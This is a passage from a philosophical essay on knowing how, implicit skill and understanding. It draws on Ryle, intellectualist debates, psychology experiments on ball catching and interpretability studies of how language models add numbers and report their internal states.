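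Knowing one answer is enough, so someone who has a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta, even though there are many other recipes. The answer also has to be about what she herself could do, so knowing how people in general play the piano is not the same as knowing how to play it.

Some objections come from other languages. A French speaker can say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for know-how that never introduces a question or a clause beginning with "that". Intellectualists reply that if a Russian sentence correctly translates an English one, the two must be true in the same circumstances, whatever words they contain. But this reply only helps if their analysis of the English sentence is correct.

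Noë (2005) went further in *Against intellectualism*, claiming that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. Glick, also a critic of their view, considers this claim unfair in *Practical modes of presentation*. Linguists had reasons unrelated to know-how for the premises about grammar and meaning, and Noë neither rejected any of those premises nor found a faulty step in the argument. Still, how English speakers use a phrase is only one source of evidence about what goes on in skilled people, and a good theory should also fit the psychology.

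### Practical modes of presentation

Stanley and Williamson need the second condition because of cases like the beginner at the swimming pool. Once he believes what his instructor tells him about the other swimmer's stroke, he seems to know that that stroke is a way for him to swim, but he would still sink.

They compare this to a more familiar puzzle. Suppose John sees in a mirror a man whose pants are on fire and does not realize that the man is himself. He believes that *that man's* pants are burning but not that *his own* are. On one common theory, both thoughts have the same proposition as their content. They differ in how John thinks of the man, and this affects what he does next. Similarly, the beginner thinks of the stroke as something he can point to, while the swimmer thinks of it practically.

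Several philosophers have found it unclear what it means to think of something practically, and John Koethe suspected that the idea presupposes the know-how it is supposed to explain. Glick argued against the more obvious suggestions. Thinking of something practically can't be the feeling of one's own limbs moving, because some people who have lost that feeling have still learned to perform bodily actions, and because knowing how to solve a puzzle need not involve moving. It can't be a memory of what the action feels like either, because a man who last wiggled his ears many years ago may have forgotten the feeling and still know how to do it.

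Glick also raised a harder problem about the order of explanation. A pianist in the middle of a difficult piece can think of her finger movements as "these movements", and perhaps nobody else can think of them in quite that way. But she may be able to have the thought only because she already knows how to play the piece. Intellectualists need it to be true instead that she knows how to play partly because she has the thought. Glick found no argument for this in the literature.

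Carlotta Pavese's account, described in the Stanford entry, is the most definite so far. She compares a practical way of thinking to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations the machine can carry out and specifies how to combine them. Someone thinks of swimming practically if she represents it through instructions she can carry out. The beginner can't do this because he can't turn the stroke he sees into movements he knows how to make.

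This is much clearer, but it implies that know-how requires ability, because anyone who represents a task in this way has the ability to do it. Stanley and Williamson had denied this requirement, which Ryle's followers had insisted on.

Stanley later tried to explain the swimming case without practical modes of presentation. He suggested that the beginner learns only how he could swim after training, whereas know-how requires knowing how he could swim in his present physical state. Glick replies with the example of Mary, a good swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is a way she can swim now, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool.

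### Know-how without ability, and ability without know-how

Stanley and Williamson argued that know-how does not require ability, citing a ski instructor who can teach a certain jump but can't do it. Many people would agree that he knows how to do it. But the case fits poorly with their own analysis, which requires him to know, of some way, that it is a way *for him* to do the jump. If he can't do it, there may be no such way. He could perhaps do it after months of practice, but in that sense the beginner at the pool could swim. It seems more accurate to say that the instructor knows how skiers do the jump than that he knows how to do it himself.

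A pianist who loses her arms in an accident is a better example. She can no longer play, yet it would be odd to say that she has forgotten how. Anti-intellectualists usually answer by distinguishing a general ability from the ability to use it in particular circumstances. A pianist on a desert island can't play because she has no piano, but nobody thinks she has lost her skill. Losing one's arms is more drastic than lacking a piano, so the comparison is imperfect. But if surgeons could give her working arms, she would presumably not have to relearn the piano from the beginning. Some recent intellectualists also accept that know-how involves ability in a conditional sense, meaning that a person who knows how to do something would succeed if she tried under the right conditions.

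Cases of ability without know-how are harder to imagine, but they are a stronger objection to the simplest forms of anti-intellectualism. Suppose a skater is wrong about how to do a jump, but a neurological condition makes her body depart from what she intends in a way that exactly cancels her mistake. She lands the jump whenever she tries it, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows how to do it. We would similarly hesitate to credit a student with know-how if her two sign errors always canceled.

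The Stanford entry takes a similar case from Katherine Hawley. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the packet without noticing, and he can't stand the tapping. She annoys him every time she tries. Philosophers on both sides agree that she does not know how to annoy him, so reliable success isn't enough for know-how.

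Intellectualists have a simple explanation, which is that neither woman has a true belief about how she succeeds. Ryle can explain the cases too, because success is only one sign of skill, and the skater lacks most of the others. If doctors cured her condition, she would start to fall and would look for the fault in the wrong place. Her advice to other skaters would also be bad.

Hawley's case suggests that know-how is tied to what people can do intentionally, and intellectualists have built another argument on this. Someone who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random does not defuse it intentionally, apparently because he does not know that it is the right wire. If acting intentionally always requires such knowledge, then people who exercise know-how intentionally also have propositional knowledge of the means.

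Kieran Setiya's counterexample is a man who has been paralyzed and does not believe that he has recovered. He tries to clench his fist and succeeds, so he clenches it intentionally without believing that he can. Pavese replies that the man may have thought it likely enough that he could, and that this degree of confidence can amount to knowledge. A man who is merely trying his luck seems unlikely to be that confident, but the intellectualists' argument is more convincing for complicated tasks like defusing a bomb.

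### Luck and degrees

Knowledge of a fact can't be right merely by luck, as Alice's stopped clock showed. If know-how is knowledge of a fact, it can't be right merely by luck either. Yuri Cath tested this in 2011 with the example of Charlie, who wants to change a light bulb but knows almost nothing about light bulbs. Charlie finds accurate instructions in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs* and understands them. He doesn't know that the book's disgruntled author filled it with misleading instructions, and that the ones for changing a light bulb are correct only by chance. Charlie's belief about how to change a bulb is justified, but it is true only by luck. Cath thought that Charlie still knows how to change one.

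If Cath is right, know-how can't be ordinary propositional knowledge. Stanley replied that similar phrases can also apply to someone who is right by luck. Suppose a teacher hands each child a slip of paper with the name of a city, and only one slip says "Vienna". When she asks who knows the capital of Austria, we might say that one child does, although that child is right by chance. This weakens Cath's argument, but it also weakens the argument from grammar, because it suggests that people sometimes say "knows what" or "knows how" of someone who has a correct answer but lacks knowledge. A 2019 experiment on people's judgments about such cases had mixed results.

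Another difficulty is that knowing how to do something comes in degrees. Ryle pointed out that a person can partly know how to do something, whereas nobody partly knows that Paris is the capital of France. People learn a fact all at once but learn a skill gradually, with practice. Pavese replies in the Stanford entry that knowing the answers to other questions comes in degrees too. Someone may partly know who came to a party because she knows about some of the guests, and one person's answer may be better than another's. Likewise, a novice may know only parts of the answer to how she could play the piano, or have a worse answer than her teacher. If the answer has to be a practical one, learning it will take time.

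This works well for someone who can play the left hand of a piece but not yet the right. It is less convincing for two pianists who can both play the whole piece, one more evenly than the other. An intellectualist has to say that the better pianist knows something more, or knows the same thing under a better practical mode of presentation. The second option relies mostly on practical modes of presentation, which are the obscure part of the theory, to explain the difference.

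### A model that writes code

Ryle and his critics wrote about people, so applying their accounts to a language model takes some interpretation. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that sorts customer records by date, and the program passes every test.

For Ryle, this would be like a single bull's-eye. The model might have reproduced a program from its training text. To find out, we would vary the task by leaving out some dates, mixing date formats, or using more records than fit in the computer's memory. We would also ask the model to find the bug in another program or explain why one method is slower. The model would have the kind of varied disposition Ryle had in mind if it could do most of this, but not if it could do only the original task.

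Ryle also required self-correction. Many coding systems let a model run its program, read the error message and try again. A model that uses the message to find and fix the fault is correcting a lapse, though the computer running the program helped detect it. The model meets Ryle's standard less well over time. The mountaineer keeps what she learns for later climbs, but ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so what it learns from a mistake normally lasts only while the mistake is in the text it is working on. Developers can save notes for it or train it further, but without such help it will start the next job no more skilled than it started this one.

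A clockmaker decides what a clock will show at noon, but a model's developers do not decide which program it will write for a stranger. Comparing the model to a very complicated clock is therefore a poor reason to give its developers the credit for what it does. It also matters little that the model's training consisted of an enormous number of repetitions. Ryle accepted that training contains plenty of drill, but objected to the fixed responses that drill produces.

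Many models write a plan before they write code, which resembles the intellectualist legend's account of skill. The regress argument applies here as well. The plan might include "check for missing dates", but the model must already have picked out that point from many irrelevant ones, and it must then write code that checks for them. It does not write another plan for each of these steps. So a written plan may improve the code, but it can't be the source of all the model's skill.

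Stanley and Williamson's account requires more. The model would have to know, of some particular way of writing the program, that it is a way for the model itself to write the program. If knowledge requires belief, this brings back the unsettled question of whether models have beliefs. An undemanding notion of belief, such as Robert Stalnaker's, would make it easier to say that they do. According to the Stanford entry, Stalnaker holds that believing something involves being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A model that regularly chose a suitable method would come close to meeting this condition, but it is unclear whether the model has desires or whether a user's request can take their place. The same question arises about intentions if know-how requires the ability to do something intentionally.

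The model would also have to represent the task practically. On Pavese's version, it would need a representation of the task of *writing the program*, broken into steps that the model can carry out. The program it produces is not that representation, because it breaks down the task of *sorting records* into operations for the computer. A model could copy the program from memory without representing how to write it. So its output on one task does not show that it meets the condition, and we would need to look at its internal workings or at how it handles unfamiliar tasks.

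Much of the code that people post online is faulty, so a model that learned a correct method by luck, from one good example among many bad ones, would be in Charlie's position. If Charlie knows how to change a light bulb, that luck does not stop the model from knowing how to sort records. The skater's kind of luck is a more serious problem. A program with two bugs that cancel each other can pass every test, and the model that wrote it may not have detected that anything is wrong. Asking the model to fix one of the bugs would be a good way to find out whether it has.

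## Saying without doing, and doing without saying

Ryle's weak chess player can recite good advice and still play badly. Other people do something well but can't say how, or explain it incorrectly. Psychologists have measured such gaps in people, and AI researchers have more recently found them in language models.

### Learning without remembering

Surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison's brain to relieve his epilepsy. According to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, a commentary on an early theory of memory, his seizures eased, but he could no longer form long-term memories and could hold information in mind for only a few minutes. Scientists who studied him called him H.M.

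The psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Most people find this hard at first. Over three days of practice, H.M. made fewer errors and kept much of his improvement from one day to the next, although he did not remember having done the task before. Many neuroscientists concluded that skills and facts belong to separate memory systems, and that being skilled at something does not require knowing facts about it.

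The philosopher Jason Stanley, who revived intellectualism with Williamson, and the neuroscientist John Krakauer reject this conclusion in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013). They point out that the experimenters told H.M. what to do each time he sat down, so he had the facts he needed while he was tracing. They also distinguish skill from motor acuity, their term for the precision of a movement. Acuity may improve without any knowledge of facts, but skill also requires knowing what to do, such as how to begin. In their view, H.M. gained acuity but could not acquire skills.

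This is a good reply to anyone who says that H.M. performed the task without knowing any facts about it, but it doesn't show that his improvement was itself knowledge of a fact. He presumably heard much the same instructions on the third day as on the first, yet he traced the star better. Stanley and Krakauer accept this, since they claim only that skill depends on knowledge of facts and say that it also involves something more. Stanley and Williamson make the stronger claim that know-how is knowledge of a fact.

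### Catching a ball

People with ordinary memories can also be wrong about what they do. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied how people decide whether to run forward or backward for a ball coming straight toward them. Earlier studies had shown that fielders rely on the angle of gaze, which is how far above the horizontal they look to see the ball.

Suppose that someone throws a ball from 20 meters away, and that it will reach the catcher's eye in two seconds. If we ignore air resistance and measure height from eye level, then after t seconds the ball is ½gt(2 − t) meters up and still 10(2 − t) meters away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the angle of gaze:

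tan(angle) = ½gt(2 − t) / 10(2 − t) = gt/20

The tangent grows at a steady rate until the ball arrives, so the angle keeps rising but more and more slowly. The catcher looks up at about 26 degrees when the ball is at its highest, and at about 44 degrees just before it reaches him, even though it has been falling for a second by then. If the ball will land in front of him, the angle starts to fall before it lands. If the ball will go over his head, the angle rises faster and faster. A fielder can therefore reach the ball without working out where it will land, by running at whatever speed keeps the angle rising more and more slowly.

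Reed and colleagues asked 18 people, who all considered themselves above average at ball games, to imagine catching a ball thrown from 20 meters away and to explain how they would know whether to move. Only one, a physics graduate student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and that student's theory of how people use it was wrong. Some of the others credited "experience" but could not describe what they had learned from it. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight and stayed where they were if it was halfway between them and the thrower. They can't really be doing this, because fielders start running the right way before the ball reaches its highest point. The angle of gaze also rises smoothly through that point, so someone watching the ball approach sees no sign that it has peaked.

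In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the angle of gaze and asked them to imagine how it would change during a catch. Most could not describe it correctly. In a third, people caught a ball and immediately chose from several descriptions of how their gaze had moved. Many chose wrongly, and some were confident in descriptions of movements that would guarantee a miss.

Two other psychologists, Shanks and St. John, had doubted whether failing to report a rule shows hidden knowledge. They suggested that native speakers might store grammar as the weights of a neural network, which nobody could be expected to report. Reed and colleagues reply that the angle of gaze is different, because anyone can tell whether she is looking up or down.

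Michael McCloskey studied beliefs about a simpler kind of motion by asking adults to predict the path of a ball leaving a curved tube that lay flat. Many thought the ball would keep curving, but it would roll in a straight line. This is weaker evidence about know-how than the catching experiments provide, because the adults only predicted the path. Someone who draws the wrong path might still put her hand in the right place to stop the ball.

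### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku performed simple tasks. They thought talking to a model could reveal only part of how it works, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. So they traced how features inside the model influenced one another. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6.

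Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other finds the last digit, using the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method schools teach. But when they traced the sum in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The description is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9, but it connected the ones to the tens in some other way than carrying.

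The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its own way of adding developed because it produced correct predictions. The catchers may have made a similar mistake. Reed and colleagues thought the catchers were imagining a ball's flight as it looks from the side, where the highest point is easy to see.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also used its last-digit feature in text that contained no written sum. The feature was active when the model read a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement had begun at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. The feature was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted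 1998 instead. Ryle looked for this sort of variety in a skill, and the model had it even though it was wrong about how it adds.

These tracing methods give a simplified picture of what happens inside a model. The finding also concerns an explanation the model gave after a one-word answer. If a model writes out the carrying before giving the total, it can use the written digits to compute the rest, so it may really be carrying.

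### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, studied which of its internal states a model can report. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token, they calculated which change in the model's activations would make the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to find states that make the model ready to mention something regardless of what it is writing.

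In one test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the state for soccer was active. When they swapped in the state for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". For many concepts, they then split the model's representation into a reportable part, built from these states, and a remainder. The reportable part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

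A model can also use information that is not in its reportable states. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven passages whose lines all ended at about the same width. When the model continued a passage, it broke lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared among its reportable states. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and in one case the model answered 46 characters. They then altered the reportable states so that any count in the forties became one in the sixties, and the model's answer changed to 65. The same alteration did not change where the model broke lines when continuing the passage.

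In this respect the model did better than the catchers, many of whom could not say what their gaze had done even when asked directly. But the researchers asked the model only for a quantity it was tracking, not how it decides where to break a line. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered wrongly when asked that kind of question about addition.

Reportable states have a larger role when a problem takes several steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, which the sentence never names. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state for spider with the one for ant, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of fifty such prompts. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and 21, 42 and 49 became prominent among its reportable states in that order. So a model may be able to report the result of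 each step even if it can't say how it carried out the step. People are often in the same position. An adult can say that she added 6 and 9 and got 15, but probably not how she remembered that they make 15.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve these states. But the method detects only concepts that a single token can express, so it may miss some reportable states.

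### Naming the right button and pressing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied models that could state the right choice but often made a different one. They used Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models from 2024. The task resembles playing a row of slot machines. The model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from several buttons, whose payouts vary randomly around different averages. If it always presses the best button it has found so far, it may never discover a better one.

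A well-known algorithm solves this problem by giving every button a score:

score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

This is a common version, where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as she presses the button more often. She always presses the button with the highest score. The score of a button she has never pressed counts as infinite, so she tries each one at least once.

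The researchers told the largest Gemma 2 model to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 versions of the game. The model calculated correctly which button to press in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

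Ryle's chess player does much the same thing, but he has to remember the right advice at the right moment, whereas Gemma 2 had just written down the calculation that showed which button to press.

Part of the problem was that the model tended not to try new buttons. When the researchers had it press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. Two smaller Gemma 2 models also improved when the researchers trained them further, rewarding choices that paid out more, and the smallest tried more of the buttons. After similar training at tic-tac-toe, the smallest model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game.

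Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly, but they did not test any. The largest Gemma 2 model is small by current standards, so these figures show that such a gap can exist, but not how common it is in the models people use now.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Another 2025 dispute was about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The recipe is simple. To move n disks, she moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then puts the other n − 1 on top of it. She moves each smaller stack by the same recipe. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

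Researchers at Apple reported that models that could solve small Tower of Hanoi puzzles failed on larger ones, and that giving them the algorithm did not help. This looked like a clear case of models having a method but being unable to carry it out.

Critics replied that the models had to list every move, and that the lists for the largest towers exceeded the models' output limits. A person who knows the recipe might also refuse to write out the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks, and we would not conclude that she didn't know how to solve the puzzle. Critics also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution.

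Marking a whole list of moves as right or wrong is also a harsh test of a long procedure. If one slip does not make another more likely, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve a ten-disk tower only about 36% of the time.

None of this excuses a model that fails on a tower whose solution would fit within its output limit. Following a procedure for a thousand steps without a mistake is a useful ability, and a model may know the procedure and still lack that ability. Most people lack it too, which is one reason they use computers for such tasks.

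### What follows for intellectualism

Anti-intellectualists often cite experts who can't explain what they do. An essay on Minds Online quotes the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and not realized it until a moment later. Stanley and Krakauer answer that such experts don't refute intellectualism, because people can know a fact without being able to put it into words. A fielder might know that the way he is running is a way to reach the ball, yet be unable to describe it.

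The catchers are a bigger problem for one of the intellectualists' own arguments. Intellectualists say that the skater whose neurological condition cancels her mistake does not know how to do the jump, because she has no true belief about how she succeeds. But some of the people Reed and colleagues studied knew how to catch even though they confidently believed something false about how they do it.

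An intellectualist can reply that the catchers also have a true, unconscious belief that guides their running. He then has to explain why the skater doesn't have one too. The obvious answer is that the catcher changes speed when the angle of gaze starts to go wrong, whereas the skater would fall if her condition changed. This is a difference in what the two can do, so Ryle could give the same answer without mentioning unconscious beliefs.

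Gemma 2's failure does less to settle the dispute, because both sides can deny that it knew how to play the button game. Ryle would point to how it played. Stanley and Williamson could say that it knew which button to press but did not think of this in a practical way. Schmied and colleagues found that written reasoning helped, but not enough. In games with ten buttons, the two larger models tried about 65% of the buttons with written reasoning and 25% without it. This fits Stanley and Krakauer's weaker claim that knowledge of facts contributes to skill.

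### Whether the gap should count against a model

We excuse the catchers because we judge their skill by whether they catch the ball. If we are asking whether Claude 3.5 Haiku knows how to add, we should excuse it for the same reason. Jordan argues in *(How) Does Artificial Intelligence Think?* that no machine has knowledge in the full sense, because machines lack consciousness. That argument would apply equally to a model that described its methods perfectly.

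The model's mistake matters more to someone who wants to learn from its explanation how it reached the answer. A student's working can mislead a teacher too. Jordan notes that almost all of us have guessed an answer at school and then made up some working. Still, a student who learned to add by carrying and says she carried probably did. A model has learned from many descriptions of carrying and can produce one whatever method it uses to add, so the same words are weaker evidence of the model's method than of the student's.

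A student who carries correctly can probably add two eight-digit numbers, given enough paper, because carrying works for numbers of any length. The model's method of combining the rough size of the total with its last digit is enough to find that 36 + 59 is 95, but it would leave most of the digits of a longer sum undecided. The model may have other ways to add longer numbers, but its explanation of 36 + 59 gives little reason to think so. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that models keep using rules of thumb alongside more general methods. If so, even an accurate description of one mechanism may leave out others that affected the answer.

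Gemma 2's behavior in the button game is harder to excuse than that of the beginner at the swimming pool. The beginner sinks because his body needs practice that words can't replace, but Gemma 2 chose a button by writing its name, so it only had to write the name that its own calculation had picked out. People sometimes have a reason for doing something similar. A diner may admit that the new dish is probably better but order her usual because she doesn't want to risk disliking it. But if someone wanted only to win as much as possible, and kept pressing familiar buttons after working out that an untried one was the better choice, we would say that she hadn't yet learned how to play, and we should say the same of the model.

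## Why knowing an explanation may fall short of understanding it

Ryle's weak chess player can recite good advice he can't use. People can also repeat a correct explanation without seeing how it explains anything. Duncan Pritchard's example is a boy who comes home with his family to find their house has burned down. In the version in Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, the boy asks the fire chief why, and the chief says the cause was faulty wiring. Pritchard holds that the boy now knows why the house burned down, because someone reliable told him the right answer. But the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down.

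If Pritchard is right, understanding why something is so is more than knowing why. This contradicts the view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, that we come to understand why something happened by learning its cause. In Peter Lipton's words, understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes".

### Two ways to know a cause

Grimm defends the older view by arguing that the boy lacks some of the knowledge. The boy may accept the sentence "The house burned down because of faulty wiring" and repeat it to his friends without thinking further about it. Or he may see how the wiring and the fire are connected, and so realize that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound and everything else had been the same. Grimm counts both cases as knowing the cause, but only the second as understanding.

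He compares this to arithmetic. Someone who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows the answer, but doesn't see that it couldn't be anything else. If a teacher adds that the sum is *necessarily* 293, they can take that on trust too and still not see it. They are like Lewis Carroll's pupil, who accepts one statement after another without seeing why the conclusion follows. Once they work out the sum, they know it in a different way, but nobody would say that they have stopped merely knowing it and started doing something else.

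Pritchard could object that even if the boy sees that sound wires would have saved the house, he doesn't know what it was about the wires that started the fire. Grimm replies that the boy does understand, but the fire chief understands more. When Grimm chops onions and his eyes water, he thinks he understands why, since he knows that the cause is the onions and not the time of day or the color of his shirt. A chemist also knows which sulfur compounds are responsible, so she can predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. If understanding required the chemistry, it could just as well require the physics too, and hardly anyone would understand anything.

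If the boy doesn't grasp even that good wiring would have made a difference, it is doubtful that he believes the chief's explanation. He may believe only that whatever the chief said is true, and repeat the words without understanding them. In that case he lacks knowledge as well as understanding. Grimm leaves open whether anyone can believe an explanation without grasping this much, because Pritchard's argument fails either way.

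This is a good reply to the claim that the boy has all the knowledge and none of the understanding, but it sets a low standard. The boy could know that good wiring would have saved the house without knowing whether switching off the power at night would have saved it too. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, suggests that we say people understand mainly to pick out those who can explain things to us. The boy would be little help to anyone with a further question, which may be why it seems odd to say that he understands. Grimm once described a similar case much as Pritchard would. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006), he imagined a mechanic telling him that a bad ignition switch had killed the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen. He had excellent reason to believe this but failed to grasp how a switch could do it.

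Grimm uses "cause" to mean anything that something else depends on. Socrates's death made Xanthippe a widow, although it exerted no physical force on her. The 4ac in the quadratic formula likewise depends on the steps of the derivation, although algebra involves no causation in the ordinary sense. He says that anyone who prefers to call understanding "knowledge of dependencies" may do so, since only the label differs.

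Other philosophers also reduce understanding to knowledge. Paulina Sliwa argues that knowing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding, which implies that the boy either understands why his house burned down or doesn't know why. Kareem Khalifa, whom Boyd quotes in *Testifying Understanding*, explains grasping as a reliable way of evaluating explanations. A person who grasps an explanation has compared it with alternatives in light of the evidence, and has chosen it by a method that could not easily have led her to a false belief. A fire investigator does this when she checks the burn marks for signs of arson or a dropped cigarette before blaming the wiring. The boy did not, because he heard only one explanation.

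### Explanations and whole subjects

The boy's case concerns a single event, but we also say that people understand baseball, quantum mechanics or the American Civil War. Philosophers call this objectual understanding because its object is a whole subject rather than the answer to one question.

In Boyd's example, a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four balls too wide to hit, which gives the batter a free trip to first base. A newcomer who learns that this batter is dangerous and the next one is weak can understand why the pitcher did this and still understand very little about baseball. Perhaps understanding baseball means understanding many things of this kind, along with how to do some of them. For Kvanvig, it requires seeing how the pieces of information fit together.

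Mistakes also affect understanding of single events and of whole subjects differently. Someone who is wrong about what caused the fire doesn't understand why the house burned down, but a historian who gets a minor date wrong can still understand the Civil War. Kvanvig writes mostly about whole subjects and Grimm mostly about single events, so an example that supports one's claims doesn't always bear on the other's.

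### Understanding by luck

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, whatever rules out knowledge should rule out understanding too. Alice, who reads the right time from a stopped clock, is right only by luck, so she doesn't know the time. In 2003 Jonathan Kvanvig argued that this kind of luck doesn't rule out understanding.

Kvanvig imagined a reader who picks up an accurate history of the Comanche, a Native American people who dominated the southern plains of North America in the 18th century. Most other books on the subject are full of mistakes, and she had no reason to prefer this one. After reading it, she can answer any question about why the Comanche were dominant. Kvanvig holds that she understands why they were dominant but does not know why, because she could so easily have picked up an inaccurate book. On his view, whether she knows depends partly on how she came by her beliefs,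 but to understand she only needs true beliefs and a view of how they explain one another.

Grimm answered in 2006 with the example of a blacksmith who likes to put chestnuts on a hot anvil. The heat makes them explode, and he times his hammer to touch each one the moment it bursts. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself shatters the chestnut. Becky walks in as this happens and concludes that the hammer shattered it. She is right, but on any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered, for the same reason she doesn't know why it did.

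Grimm then distinguished two ways Kvanvig's reader might have been lucky. If the book's author had made everything up and happened to be right, the reader would neither know nor understand why the Comanche were dominant. If the author was a careful expert and only the other books on the shelf were bad, Grimm thought the reader might well both know and understand. He noted that people tend to say a child knows Austria's capital if she happens to get the only correct book, and they might say the same of the child whose slip of paper says "Vienna". But if she had already read and believed twenty worthless books on other subjects, we would be less willing to say that she knew or that she understood. He argued that our judgments about knowing and understanding change together in every version.

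It is hard to see why Becky should do worse than the reader with the expert's book, because there was nothing wrong with her eyesight either. Pritchard's simpler rule is that someone can still understand when only the surroundings are misleading, but not when luck connects the belief to the truth. So he would say the reader understands if her author was an expert, but not if the author was guessing.

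Kvanvig and Grimm both relied on their own intuitions about these stories, so it matters whether other people share them. In *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo gave each of 154 people one of four stories about Becky. In the first, the hammer breaks the chestnut, as it normally does. In the second, it breaks the chestnut only this once, as in Grimm's example. In the third, Becky has swallowed a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happens to match what the blacksmith is doing. In the fourth, the heat breaks the chestnut, so Becky is wrong. About half the participants rated whether she *knew* why the chestnut exploded, and the others rated whether she *understood* why, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

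People were about as willing to say that Becky knew or understood in Grimm's story as in the ordinary one. Their ratings dropped to around the middle of the scale in the hallucination story, and were lowest when she was wrong. Ratings for "knows" and "understands" did not differ significantly in any of the stories, or in a second experiment in which 46 people rated both. In another version, the researchers asked whether she knew or understood *that* the chestnut exploded. The averages were 6.62 for knowing and 6.50 for understanding in Grimm's story, and 4.22 and 4.33 in the hallucination story.

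Kvanvig's own examples gave him little more support. In one, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles particles into a man with true beliefs about physics. Kvanvig thinks that such a man could understand physics without knowing any. Eighty people read one of two stories about a man who can explain Mercury's orbit, either because he had studied the subject or because lightning had created him with that ability. Those who read the lightning story were only slightly less willing to credit him with knowledge or understanding, and the drop was about the same for both. Another 82 people read about someone who learned about the Comanche from a library book. They rated that person's knowledge higher than their understanding, but whether the library's other books were accurate made no significant difference.

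Finally, 98 people read about someone who had read either an ordinary history of the Comanche or one whose author had hallucinated everything and happened to be right. The hallucinated book made people less willing to say the reader understood the history, or that she knew or understood why the Comanche were dominant. It had no significant effect on whether they said she *knew the history*. This is the reverse of what Kvanvig predicted, since luck counted against understanding a subject but not against knowing it.

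The groups were small, and failing to find a difference between knowing and understanding is weak evidence that there is none. In the first experiment, the researchers also excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for wrong answers about the story, though including them did not change the pattern. Still, across five experiments, the researchers found no sign of the gap that Kvanvig's argument depends on. The results did not clearly support Grimm either, since most participants thought Becky both knew and understood why the chestnut exploded.

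Grimm later became less sure that luck rules out understanding. He wrote that perhaps we care mainly about whether someone grasps how things depend on one another, and less about how she came to grasp it. He added that if understanding can be lucky, then so can the kind of knowledge he identifies with it. The case of Charlie, who learned to change a light bulb from an unreliable book, suggests that other knowledge may be lucky too. But if Grimm's view that understanding is knowledge is compatible with either answer about luck, we can't test it with examples of lucky understanding.

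### Passing understanding on

A tourist who asks a stranger for directions to the Sears Tower can come to know the way mostly through the stranger's efforts. Linda Zagzebski thinks nobody can hand over understanding like this. She writes that "the person's own mind has to do the 'work' of understanding." In her view, a teacher can at best recreate the conditions that produced her own understanding and hope the student acquires it.

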